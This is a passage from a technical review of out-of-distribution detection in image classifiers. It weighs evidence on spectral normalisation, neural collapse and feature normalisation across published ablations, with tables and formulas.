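| GPDNN | 95.8 | 87.6 |

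The constrained GPDNN is DUE itself. The unconstrained model's AUROC of 49.8 is chance level, but the two columns differ in the whole network as well as in the constraint. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the constraint alone makes the features of house numbers overlap with those of photographs. The unconstrained model uses VGG-19, which has no skip connections and was also the less accurate classifier, at about 93.6% compared with 95.7%.

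The VGG-19 column also suggests that the missing constraint does not explain the whole failure. GPDNN reached 87.6 with the same unconstrained architecture, and Mukhoti and colleagues got 89.3 from a similar network, VGG-16, by fitting Gaussians to its features after ordinary training. Since a VGG network can support fairly good detection of house numbers, something about SV-DKL itself must have contributed to its score of 49.8. It could be the way the method trains the features, or its Gaussian process, whose inducing points have to lie on a fixed grid.

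To separate the effects, one would also need a Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation and a VGG network with it.

### DDU's ablation

Mukhoti and colleagues trained all four combinations, with VGG-16 in place of VGG-19, and scored each with the same Gaussian feature density. The figures are averages over 25 runs:

| Trained on | Network | Spectral normalisation | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
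|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | no | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | yes | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | no | 89.25 | 86.55 | 86.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | yes | 89.62 | 86.37 | 86.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | no | 87.54 | – | 78.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | yes | 87.53 | – | 83.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | no | 75.65 | – | 74.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | yes | 75.99 | – | 74.06 |

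With CIFAR-10 as the training set, spectral normalisation improved the Wide ResNet's AUROC on SVHN by 1.8 points. This nearly halved the share of pairs of in-distribution and OOD images ranked in the wrong order, from 3.9% to 2.1%. On the near-OOD sets, the gain was less than half a point. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, there was no gain on SVHN but a gain of 5 points on Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set. If spectral normalisation mainly preserved coarse differences between images, it should help more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. The CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction, but the CIFAR-100 results contradict it.

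The VGG-16 rows fit the bi-Lipschitz argument better. Without a skip connection, limiting the weights provides no lower bound, and the changes in these rows are all below 0.4 points, with slight gains on SVHN and slight losses on the other sets. (Venkataramanan and Denzler's neural process did gain from an upper bound on a VGG-16, so this may depend on the detector.)

The difference between architectures was much larger than the effect of spectral normalisation. Without normalisation, the Wide ResNet beat VGG-16 on SVHN by 6.8 points after training on CIFAR-10 and by 11.9 after training on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which make the features sensitive to the input, matter more than the smoothness that spectral normalisation adds. They may be right, but the two networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy. With softmax entropy, the gap between the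 same CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN was even larger (94.4 for the Wide ResNet and 85.8 for VGG-16), so the Wide ResNet's advantage isn't specific to detectors that measure distance. Less overlap between the features would improve both scores, but a generally better classifier might too.

For networks trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on SVHN from 77.4 to 85.4 but did not improve that of feature density. On Tiny ImageNet, feature density scored 78.1 without spectral normalisation, below softmax entropy at 81.5. With it, feature density scored 83.1, slightly above softmax entropy at 82.6. Most of the 5-point gain in feature density therefore closed its gap with softmax entropy, and switching from softmax entropy on an unconstrained network to DDU would gain only 1.6 points.

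These results also depend on how DDU fits its Gaussians. Mukhoti and colleagues later compared a separate covariance matrix for each class with the pooled matrix used in the Mahalanobis score, and preferred separate ones. For CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, the spectrally normalised Wide ResNet scored 83.1 with separate matrices and 68.9 with a pooled one. Against SVHN, the pooled matrix did better, 92.5 to 87.5. These differences come from the detector alone and are at least as large as any effect of spectral normalisation in the table. The SVHN result also shows that the network's features separated the two datasets better than the DDU score of 87.5 suggests, so an unchanged DDU score doesn't prove that spectral normalisation left the features unchanged.

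### Ambiguous digits and ImageNet

Other experiments with DDU compare networks that differ in several ways at once. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks for their test with ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. Feature density reached an AUROC of 71.4 with LeNet (a small early network), 89.0 with VGG-16 and 99.9 with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. Softmax entropy had an AUROC between 83 and 84 with all three.

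The ResNet-18 result rules out serious collapse in this test. Images with the same features have the same density, so two sets of images with clearly separate densities must have separate features. The reverse does not hold, because images with very different features can also have the same density. The lower scores of LeNet and VGG-16 are therefore compatible with collapse but don't prove it. The comparison also lacks a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so it can't show whether the architecture, spectral normalisation or both were responsible for the higher score.

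The same team used the digits for active learning, in which a model is used repeatedly to select the unlabelled images that seem most useful to label next. The pool had 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, which are of little use for training. Selecting images by the feature density of a ResNet-18 gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, whereas selecting by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. Using the feature density of a VGG-16 also gave considerably worse results than using the ResNet-18's.

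On ImageNet, every network scored low. Researchers chose the images in the OOD set, ImageNet-O, from other classes because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, so softmax entropy scored about 50.5, no better than chance. Feature density scored 51.7 with VGG-16, 59.4 with ResNet-50 and 63.2 with a wider ResNet-50. This is again the order one would expect if residual connections help, but the VGG-16 lacked both residual connections and spectral normalisation. Revised figures from 2023 are higher for the residual networks, at 71.3 and 73.1, so the 2021 figures understate how well the method can perform.

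An ensemble of three VGG-16 networks scored 56.6 on ImageNet-O using the disagreement between their predictions, compared with 51.7 for a single network using feature density. An ensemble can flag an out-of-distribution image even if every member maps it to the features of in-distribution images, because one network may place it among dogs and another among trucks. Ensembles therefore depend less on distance-preserving features than DDU does.

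### Does a stronger constraint mean better detection?

If the constraint is what makes these detectors work, strengthening it should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation in several such methods, including DUQ, SNGP and DDU. For some of the techniques, strength correlated only weakly with the quality of OOD detection and of the uncertainty estimates.

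This counts against the simple account, but less than it might seem. The best setting may lie between a constraint too loose to have any effect and one strict enough to damage the classifier. A relationship that rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero even if the constraint matters a great deal. Batch normalisation also rescales the layers, so changing the spectral normalisation coefficient may have little effect on the actual limit on a residual branch.

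Postels and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimates predict mistakes. They corrupted images with increasing severity and checked whether a method's uncertainty rose as its classifier became less accurate. They did the same for semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Many of the methods did poorly at this, even though they detected OOD inputs well.

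A feature distance can detect OOD inputs well and still predict the classifier's errors poorly, because predicting errors also requires information about what the classifier does with those inputs. Suppose light blur moves the features of every photograph away from the training features, but the classifier still gets 90% of them right. Heavy noise might move the features just as far and reduce accuracy to 40%. The distance would correctly mark both sets as unusual, but it wouldn't show that the classifier is much less accurate on the noisy one. A good AUROC for detecting images of house numbers is therefore not enough to establish that a feature distance can identify when to distrust a classifier.

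### The cost of keeping irrelevant differences

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compares networks as the constraints are added one at a time. They trained DUE and NatPN, a method that learns a more flexible density model of the features, with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. In toy problems the full constraint reduced collapse, and they attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. This agrees with DDU's ablation and is better evidence about residual connections, because the unconstrained networks weren't a different design like VGG.

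Reducing feature collapse did not always improve detection. The constraint could help on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

The constraint also made the classifiers worse on shifted data, meaning images of the familiar classes with a changed appearance. One test used coloured digits after training on grey ones. Colour is useless for telling grey digits apart, and a network that ignores it will classify a red 7 as easily as a grey one. If the constraint keeps colour in the features, the red 7's features move away from those of the grey digits. This helps a detector that should flag the red 7, but it can cause the classifier to make mistakes, because its training didn't include coloured digits. Whether this is a drawback depends on the application. Staff at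 a hospital with a new scanner might want the system to handle the slightly different images, or they might prefer a warning.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried adding a loss that rewards the network if a decoder can reconstruct the input from its features. The loss helped a little on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, and in toy problems some input dimensions still collapsed completely.

Other choices had a larger effect than either constraint. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised DUE's average OOD detection score from 81.7 to 90.2.

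### Preserving distance or just regularising?

Spectral normalisation keeps weights small, and almost any method that does so can make a network smoother and more accurate on new data. It might therefore improve uncertainty estimates for reasons unrelated to preserving distances between inputs. To test this, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared spectral normalisation with another regulariser in a setting where they could compute the correct uncertainty.

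They took the inputs of 13 real tables of data, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and wine, and replaced the numbers to predict with values from random functions plus noise. Because they chose the distribution of the functions and the noise themselves, they could work out which functions remain plausible after seeing the training data. The spread of these functions at an input x, the posterior variance, is the uncertainty that an ideal learner would have there. A second target, the posterior excess risk, adds the network's own error:

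$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]+\bigl(\mathbb E[f(x)]-\hat y(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here f ranges over the plausible functions and ŷ(x) is the network's prediction. An uncertainty method's score is the rank correlation between its estimates and the correct values across test inputs.

In the main benchmark, a version of SNGP reached a correlation of 0.65 with the excess risk, while deep kernel learning without spectral normalisation reached 0.38. But these two methods also have different output layers. A separate experiment therefore took eight neural-network methods and trained each in three ways:

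- The plain version used the settings from the main benchmark.
- The second version applied spectral normalisation to every layer of the feature extractor, with a coefficient between 0.5 and 3.
- The third used no spectral normalisation but strong weight decay, between 0.01 and 1, where the plain networks had at most 0.01.

Wizgall and colleagues tuned the other settings separately for each version. They used 13 datasets, three families of random functions and five repetitions, which gave 195 comparisons per method.

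Distance preservation was measured on the closest quarter of 20,000 random pairs of test inputs. The measure was the rank correlation between input distance and feature distance across these pairs. A value of 1 means that both distances rank the pairs in the same order. Shrinking every feature distance by the same factor leaves the measure unchanged.

Spectral normalisation raised this measure for all eight methods, by 0.21 on average (95% interval 0.17 to 0.25). Weight decay left it practically unchanged, with an average change of 0.01. The effect on the uncertainty estimates varied:

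| Method | Preservation, spectral norm. | Correlation with posterior variance, spectral norm. | Same, weight decay | Prediction error, spectral norm. | Same, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.172 | +0.077 | +0.033 | ×0.48 | ×0.70 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.155 | +0.092 | +0.041 | ×0.38 | ×0.64 |
| DEUP | +0.345 | +0.258 | +0.023 | ×0.44 | ×0.91 |
| Evidential network | +0.184 | +0.154 | +0.035 | ×0.48 | ×0.78 |
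| SWAG | +0.237 | −0.135 | −0.012 | ×0.62 | ×0.88 |
| Dropout | +0.244 | −0.002 | −0.023 | ×0.83 | ×0.93 |
| Ensemble | +0.179 | −0.021 | −0.025 | ×0.78 | ×0.93 |
| Ensemble on data subsets | +0.150 | −0.065 | −0.060 | ×0.75 | ×0.89 |

The first four methods read their uncertainty from the features of a single network, and all of them improved. The Laplace method shows why features matter here. It treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain and computes

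$$u(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \Lambda=\tau I+\sum_i \frac{\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top}{v_i}$$

where φ(x) is the feature vector, the sum runs over the training inputs, v_i is the estimated noise at each, and τ reflects how small the weights were expected to be beforehand. Like the Mahalanobis score, this gives more weight to directions in which the training features hardly extend. It depends on the input only through φ(x), so it inherits any collapse. The other four methods measure how much predictions vary between networks or random versions of one network. None of them improved, although their features preserved distances better too.

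The results so far are consistent with the distance explanation, but a better fit to the data could improve the uncertainty estimates by itself. As the last two columns show, spectral normalisation cut the prediction error of the first four methods by more than half, while weight decay cut it by 9% to 36%. Weight decay therefore had a weaker regularising effect, whatever its nominal strength.

Wizgall and colleagues used regression to predict each change in the correlation with posterior variance from the changes in distance preservation, prediction error and depth, plus an indicator for spectral normalisation. Over all methods, the indicator's coefficient was 0.11 standard deviations when it was the only predictor, but 0.01 (interval −0.09 to 0.09) when the model included the other changes. Distance preservation had a clear effect (0.15, interval 0.05 to 0.25), and the effect of prediction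 error was smaller and uncertain.

For the two Laplace methods, the relationship also held among the spectrally normalised networks alone. The more normalisation improved preservation, the more the uncertainty estimates improved, even after adjusting for prediction error. DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the errors of the first, and the evidential network showed no such relationship, although they had the largest gains in the table. Preservation is therefore a good explanation for the Laplace methods, but spectral normalisation must also help in some other way.

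Levels of preservation weren't randomly assigned, so the regression can't fully rule out a common cause. Separate tuning also changed the networks' architecture. With function-space Laplace, for example, the tuned networks averaged 2.6 residual blocks with spectral normalisation and 1.4 without.

Deeper plain networks preserved distances worse for all eight methods, as the theory of random networks would suggest, with an average correlation of −0.57. Width had no consistent relationship with distance preservation. Spectral normalisation restored more of the lost distance preservation in deeper networks. These networks had at most four residual blocks, and Wizgall and colleagues think the benefit might be greater in larger ones.

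Distances were easier to preserve in this experiment than they are with images. The tables have between 4 and 21 input columns, and the networks turn these into at least 32 features, so the theorem that rules out bi-Lipschitz maps to fewer dimensions doesn't apply. The networks also had no batch normalisation, which can counteract the limit on the weights. They were still not strictly guaranteed to preserve distances, because each block applied ReLU after adding the skip connection, and ReLU turns different negative values into zero.

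### White wine and red wine

Wizgall and colleagues also ran an OOD test, training on white wines described by eleven chemical measurements and using red wines as OOD data. Most red wines are far from white ones in these measurements, so for a second version of the test they selected red and white wines with the same distribution of Mahalanobis distances from the training data. This left about 134 of each.

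| Score | All wines | Equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 93.3 | 42.4 |
| Laplace with spectral normalisation | 98.2 | 58.0 |
| Function-space Laplace | 95.0 | 49.7 |
| Function-space Laplace with spectral normalisation | 97.6 | 53.9 |
| Ensemble | 96.8 | 66.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the raw measurements | 98.2 | 53.7 |
| Classifier trained on red and white labels | 99.7 | 95.4 |

On all wines, spectral normalisation raised both Laplace methods to about the level of the Mahalanobis distance on the raw measurements, but not beyond it. If a network preserves input distances, its detector can use them, and here distance separates the two kinds of wine almost completely. When distance no longer separates them, both methods do only slightly better than chance, and the ensemble does best. The labelled classifier shows that the measurements still contain nearly all the information needed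 to tell the wines apart. The remaining red wines have unusual combinations of values, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity, but are not unusually far from the training data.

This result comes from one pair of datasets with a small matched sample, but it illustrates a limit that also applies to images. Unless training adds something useful, a detector that relies on preserved input distances can separate inputs no better than those distances do. Pixel distance is a much poorer guide for photographs than chemical measurements are for wine.

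## Tight class clusters, feature length and feature normalisation

Long training rearranges a classifier's features even if nothing limits the weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the data). This is well beyond the point where the networks stop making mistakes on their training images. In this late phase, the features and the final classifier approached a symmetric arrangement that they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

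- The features of each class shrink towards the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all features, approach equal lengths and equal angles to each other. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C−1), which is the widest separation that all pairs can have at once.
- Each class's weight vector in the final classifier approaches the direction of its class average.
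- The classifier approaches a simple rule, which is to choose the class whose average is nearest.

With three classes the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120°, so the class averages form an equilateral triangle around the overall average. Early in training, the features form a broad cloud around each corner, and the clouds overlap. By the end, the clouds have shrunk to specks at the corners, and each weight vector points from the centre to one corner.

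The usual measure of the first property compares two covariance matrices:

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1C\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Σ_W is the scatter of the training features around their class averages, the same pooled matrix as in the Mahalanobis score. Σ_B is the scatter of the class averages around the overall average. The dagger denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class averages differ. Suppose the corners of the triangle are 4 units from its centre and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class averages have a variance of 8 in each of the plane's two directions, so the measure is (1/8 + 1/8)/3, or about 0.083. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the measure falls to about 0.00083.

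This measure leaves out any scatter at right angles to the triangle. Ten class averages differ in at most nine directions, so for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 it ignores at least 503 of the 512 feature directions. A network can therefore have a value near zero while images of the same class still differ in many other ways. (The strict definition of the first property, in which Σ_W itself goes to zero, does cover all directions.)

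Neural collapse describes training images, whereas a detector has to tell OOD images from new ID images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training data but reported a "failure of test collapse" for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary test images therefore take up some of the space around the training clusters.

### Why collapse could help or hurt

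Tight clusters leave more empty space where the features of OOD images can fall. In the triangle, an image whose features fall at the centre is 4 standard deviations from every class if the standard deviation is 1, and 40 if it is 0.1. But none of the four properties concerns OOD images, so a network that maps every dog image to almost the same point may map wolf images there too.

The effect on the Mahalanobis score depends on how much the differences between OOD features and the class means shrink relative to the scatter of the training features. If both shrink by the same factor, the score stays the same, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If the differences shrink more than the scatter, the score gets worse, and if they shrink less, it improves. The theory of neural collapse doesn't determine which of these happens, so the question needs experiments.

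### Speeding up collapse

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made one change to DDU, the detector that fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. During training, they divided each feature vector by its length before passing it to the final classifier, so only its direction affected the class scores. This is called feature normalisation, or L2 normalisation.

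The preprint *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares 15 networks per setting, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. ResNet-18s trained for 60 epochs with feature normalisation had a higher average AUROC than ordinary ones trained for 350, and their lowest AUROC was 4.7 points higher, though their classification accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. ResNet-50s trained for 100 epochs with normalisation had an average AUROC about 1 point lower than ordinary ones trained for longer, but their lowest AUROC was 2.4 points higher. At 60 epochs, most measures of collapse were about ten times lower (meaning more collapse) with normalisation than without.

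Normalisation increased collapse and improved detection, but the collapse may not have caused the improvement. In ordinary ResNet-18s, AUROC rose as the angles between class averages became more equal, with a correlation of −0.89 between AUROC and the deviation from equal angles. However, both change as a network learns, and the correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350.

A second experiment gives better evidence about cause. Haas and colleagues took the 15 ordinary networks at epoch 50 and continued training them with a loss made up only of collapse measures. After two epochs, their average AUROC had risen by 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for copies that continued with cross-entropy. The copies' average gain never exceeded 1.7 points in 20 epochs. But after about seven epochs with the collapse loss, nearly all the networks trained on it were doing worse than at their peak.

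### Collapse across layers

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a single network instead. They trained a VGG-17 on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, and measured collapse and performance on four OOD datasets at various layers. Layers with more collapse detected OOD images better (a correlation of 0.77) but generalised worse (−0.60).

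"Generalisation" here means that a new classifier, trained on a layer's features with labels for the OOD classes, can tell those classes apart. Detection used the energy score, which depends only on the class scores:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(z)=-\log\sum_c e^{w_c^\top z+b_c}$$

The energy score is high when all the class scores are low. The two correlations therefore measure different things. The new classifier tests whether the features still carry information about unfamiliar classes, while the energy score tests whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar images without having seen any. Collapsed layers did worse on the first test and better on the second.

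The correlations don't establish what would happen if one made a particular layer more collapsed. Later layers tend to be more collapsed, but they also differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as how closely their features relate to the classes. Harun and colleagues propose using two sets of features. In the main part of the network, an extra loss pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

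$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_n\log\min_{i\ne n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert$$

where z̄ is the normalised feature vector. If two vectors coincide, the loss becomes infinite, so it discourages the first property of neural collapse. A further module with a fixed, symmetric arrangement of class directions then encourages collapse just before the classifier. The first set of features serves to learn new classes and the second to detect them, and they report good results on both tasks.

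### Pulling features towards their class centres

The May 2026 study *Don't Collapse Your Features* concluded, by contrast, that tight clusters make out-of-distribution detection worse. The study compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each feature vector and its class centre. With CenterLoss, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the AUROC fell from 93.7 to 91.6 on SVHN and from 90.8 to 89.6 on 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The average AUROC, which also includes random noise, fell from 94.8 to 93.7.

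This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from one training run. Five runs with CenterLoss averaged an AUROC of 93.4 ± 0.85, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The detector's final stage was also trained partly on SVHN images, although a version trained only on noise did about as well.

Even if the effect is real, it is compatible with the other results. CenterLoss pulls features in but has no term that pushes the class centres apart, while full neural collapse involves both. Normal training was also already tightening the network's clusters, and Haas and colleagues' experiment suggests that extra tightening stops helping fairly soon.

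### Does collapse hide simple images?

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that neural collapse makes detectors miss images that should be easy to detect, such as handwritten digits. They attribute this to features varying so much along the class directions that differences in other directions barely affect ordinary distances. In their Wide ResNets, the main directions had 28 times as much variance as the rest for CIFAR-10 and 490 times for CIFAR-100.

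Suppose a training image's nearest neighbours are typically 0.5 away along the main directions, and the scatter in the remaining directions is 0.01. An OOD image that is also 0.5 away along the main directions but 0.1 away in the others is at a total distance of √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.51. A nearest-neighbour detector would barely distinguish it from a training image, even though the 0.1 difference is ten times the normal scatter.

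Their method, D-KNN, computes a nearest-neighbour distance separately in the main and remaining directions, rescales each by its mean and standard deviation on ID data, and averages the two. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and MNIST digits as OOD data, D-KNN cut the FPR95 from 31.3% with the plain nearest-neighbour score to 2.3%. The average over seven OOD sets fell from 36.8% to 26.7%. The remaining directions therefore contain useful information that the plain score misses.

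But collapse is not a good explanation for all of these failures, as other results from the same work suggest:

| CIFAR-100 network | OOD set | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | MNIST | 99.8 | 43.4 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 71.4 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| DenseNet | MNIST | 88.6 | 72.3 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 81.9 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 95.1 |

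The energy score of the same Wide ResNet separates MNIST almost perfectly, so the network does respond differently to digits. The masking argument can't explain why the Mahalanobis score does worse than chance on MNIST, because that score already measures each direction against its own scatter. With the DenseNet, plain nearest neighbours did slightly better than D-KNN on both sets.

Peng and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. They say that such networks often collapse more severely than ordinary ones. Nearest-neighbour detection still improved, with the FPR95 on MNIST falling from 24.2% to 6.5%, which suggests that collapse is not the main problem.

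The proof that D-KNN works under full collapse assumes a fixed gap between the ID and OOD distances while the ID scatter goes to zero. The main question is whether this gap remains, since training may also shrink the OOD differences. Another headline result is that D-KNN reaches an AUROC of 94.9 on images with Gaussian noise, compared with 79.7 for softmax confidence, but plain nearest neighbours already reached 93.4.

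These experiments suggest that the effect of collapse depends on how much there is, how training produces it and which score is used. With the Wide ResNet, for example, the energy score does much better on MNIST than on SVHN, while the Mahalanobis score does much worse. This may be because the length of the feature vectors affects the two scores differently.

### Why unfamiliar images have shorter features

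In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that common detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar patterns rather than the presence of something new. Many features have large values when a particular pattern, such as a wheel or fur, appears in the image. An unfamiliar object contains fewer of the patterns the network has learned, so its feature vector is shorter, as Pearce and colleagues also argued, and its class scores are lower.

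In a DenseNet trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about 10 features above 1 on average, while images of the other four had about 6. In another study, images of unfamiliar classes had shorter feature vectors even in a ResNet-18 trained without labels, so classification training isn't the only cause.

To check that the missing activity comes from the object, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and held out seven others. They then blurred the object, but not the background, in each familiar image. A feature that weakened must have been responding to the object. For the unfamiliar image with the lowest top score, they compared each feature's contribution to that score with its usual contribution for the predicted class. The total shortfall was about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from features that respond to objects and support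 the class. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the top score.

The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will miss unfamiliar objects made of familiar parts, because these should activate many features and get a high class score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes such a "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake new classes for similar training classes. A detector based on feature length should therefore do better on far-OOD than on near-OOD images.

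Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, explain this differently. Training moves the ID features outwards from the origin to form the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. The network is not trained on OOD images, so nothing moves their features outwards.

Cross-entropy favours long features, although the arrangement alone doesn't require them, since a small triangle is as symmetric as a large one. Suppose three weight vectors of length 1 are at 120° to each other, and a feature vector points exactly at the correct one. The correct class gets a probability of 69% if the feature vector has length 1 and 99.9% if it has length 5, so the longer vector has a lower loss even though its direction is the same. This explains why training lengthens the features of training images, but OOD images pass through the same weights, so their features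 could become longer as well. Under the familiarity hypothesis, OOD features stay shorter because weights that respond strongly to wheels and fur have less effect on images without them.

### When length carries no information

Neural collapse can also make length less useful. Its first property places every training image's features close to their class average, and its second makes the class averages equal in length, so all training images have features of similar length. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) suggests that this happens because networks produce features of similar length for any image. In ordinary ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the average length was roughly the same for CIFAR-10, SVHN, random noise and photographs with scrambled pixels. Length still separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC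 of 77.8, so the lengths did differ slightly.

Liu and Qin's own detector, NCI, allows a comparison of direction and length. Its score measures how closely the features h, minus their overall average μ_G, point in the direction of the predicted class's weight vector, and adds the sum of the absolute feature values:

$$\mathrm{NCI}(h)=\cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

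High values indicate familiar images. The table gives the average AUROC with and without the second term:

| Network | Training data | Direction only | Direction and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.22 | 92.20 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.41 | 88.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 93.26 | 93.64 |
| Swin v2 | ImageNet | 78.87 | 80.97 |

Feature length adds nothing on CIFAR-10 but adds more than 4 points for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network has tighter clusters. This fits the idea that strong collapse makes feature lengths more equal, though the two networks also differ in depth, image size and number of classes.

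How length is measured matters too. On the ResNet-50, with iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) as OOD data, adding the sum of the feature values raised the AUROC from 92.7 to 97.0. Adding the Euclidean length raised it only to 94.0, and adding the largest single value had no effect. Of the three measures, the sum depends most on how many features are active, so these results would be expected if unfamiliar images lack many familiar patterns.

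Feature length may also explain the odd results for MNIST. If digits activate few of a CIFAR-100 network's features, their class scores are low, and the energy score flags them. Their features would also vary little in the directions that the Mahalanobis score weights most heavily, so the digits could look closer to a class than real photographs do. Peng and colleagues didn't report feature lengths, so this is a guess.

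### Normalising during training

If cross-entropy makes feature lengths uniform, removing length from the loss should let them vary. Haas and colleagues normalised features during training but not afterwards, and used the raw length of the feature vector as the score, treating inputs with short vectors as OOD. The networks trained with and without feature normalisation were otherwise of the same type, and all used spectral normalisation.

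| Network | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, normalised | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8 | 97.4 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 98.6 | 77.7 | 90.4 |

The normalised networks needed 60 or 100 epochs of training, compared with 350 for the ordinary ones. Their accuracy was slightly lower for VGG-16 (92.0% instead of 92.4%) and ResNet-18 (92.6% instead of 93.7%) and slightly higher for ResNet-50. Out-of-distribution detection also improved a lot for VGG-16, so the benefit doesn't depend on residual connections.

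This is consistent with the earlier finding that normalisation speeds up neural collapse, because only the feature directions collapse faster. The raw feature lengths, which no longer affect the loss, become more varied.

To see why the lengths grow, note that the loss now depends only on the direction of z, so making z longer or shorter has no effect on it. The gradient with respect to z therefore has no component along z. A step Δ at right angles to z changes its length to

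$$\lVert z+\Delta\rVert=\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

which is always an increase. For example, a vector of length 10 that moves sideways by 2 ends up with a length of 10.2. Normalisation hides this growth from the classifier but doesn't undo it.

Real training is more complicated, because it changes weights that all images share, and weight decay works against the growth. To test the argument, Haas and colleagues sorted training images by their final feature length and found that the longest vectors had changed most during training. This is partly to be expected, since a vector can't become long without changing a lot, but they didn't find the same pattern in ordinary networks. The argument also covers only training images. For OOD images, they speculate that weights for common features get more updates and therefore grow more. An image without those features would then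 have a short feature vector, which is broadly consistent with the familiarity hypothesis.

The large gains in the table partly reflect a weak baseline, since feature length is a poor score for an ordinary network. On both OOD sets, DDU with a Wide ResNet scored about the same as the normalised ResNet-50. Normalisation makes a very simple score competitive with these methods, but not clearly better. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation improved OOD detection from 83.0 to 91.1 on SVHN, but only from 73.2 to 77.1 on CIFAR-10, which is near-OOD.

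### Normalising only in the detector

Another option is to divide features by their length just before computing a distance, which needs no retraining. *MahaVar* reports that this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 66.9 to 82.8 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD sets. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 88.1 to 90.8.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form one Gaussian cloud. If images of the same class have features with similar directions but different lengths, the cloud becomes elongated, and a pooled covariance matrix fits it poorly. Normalising the features removes this variation in length, but a detector can then no longer distinguish two vectors with the same direction. For example, if a photograph of a truck has the features (10, 5) and a house number has (2, 1), both become (0.89, 0.45).

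A detector can avoid this loss by using direction and length separately. Liu and Qin added the sum of the feature values to the nearest-neighbour score, which is computed from normalised features. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, this raised the average AUROC from 82.4 to 86.4, while the sum alone reached 78.9. So normalisation had removed useful information, even though the nearest-neighbour score worked fairly well without that information.

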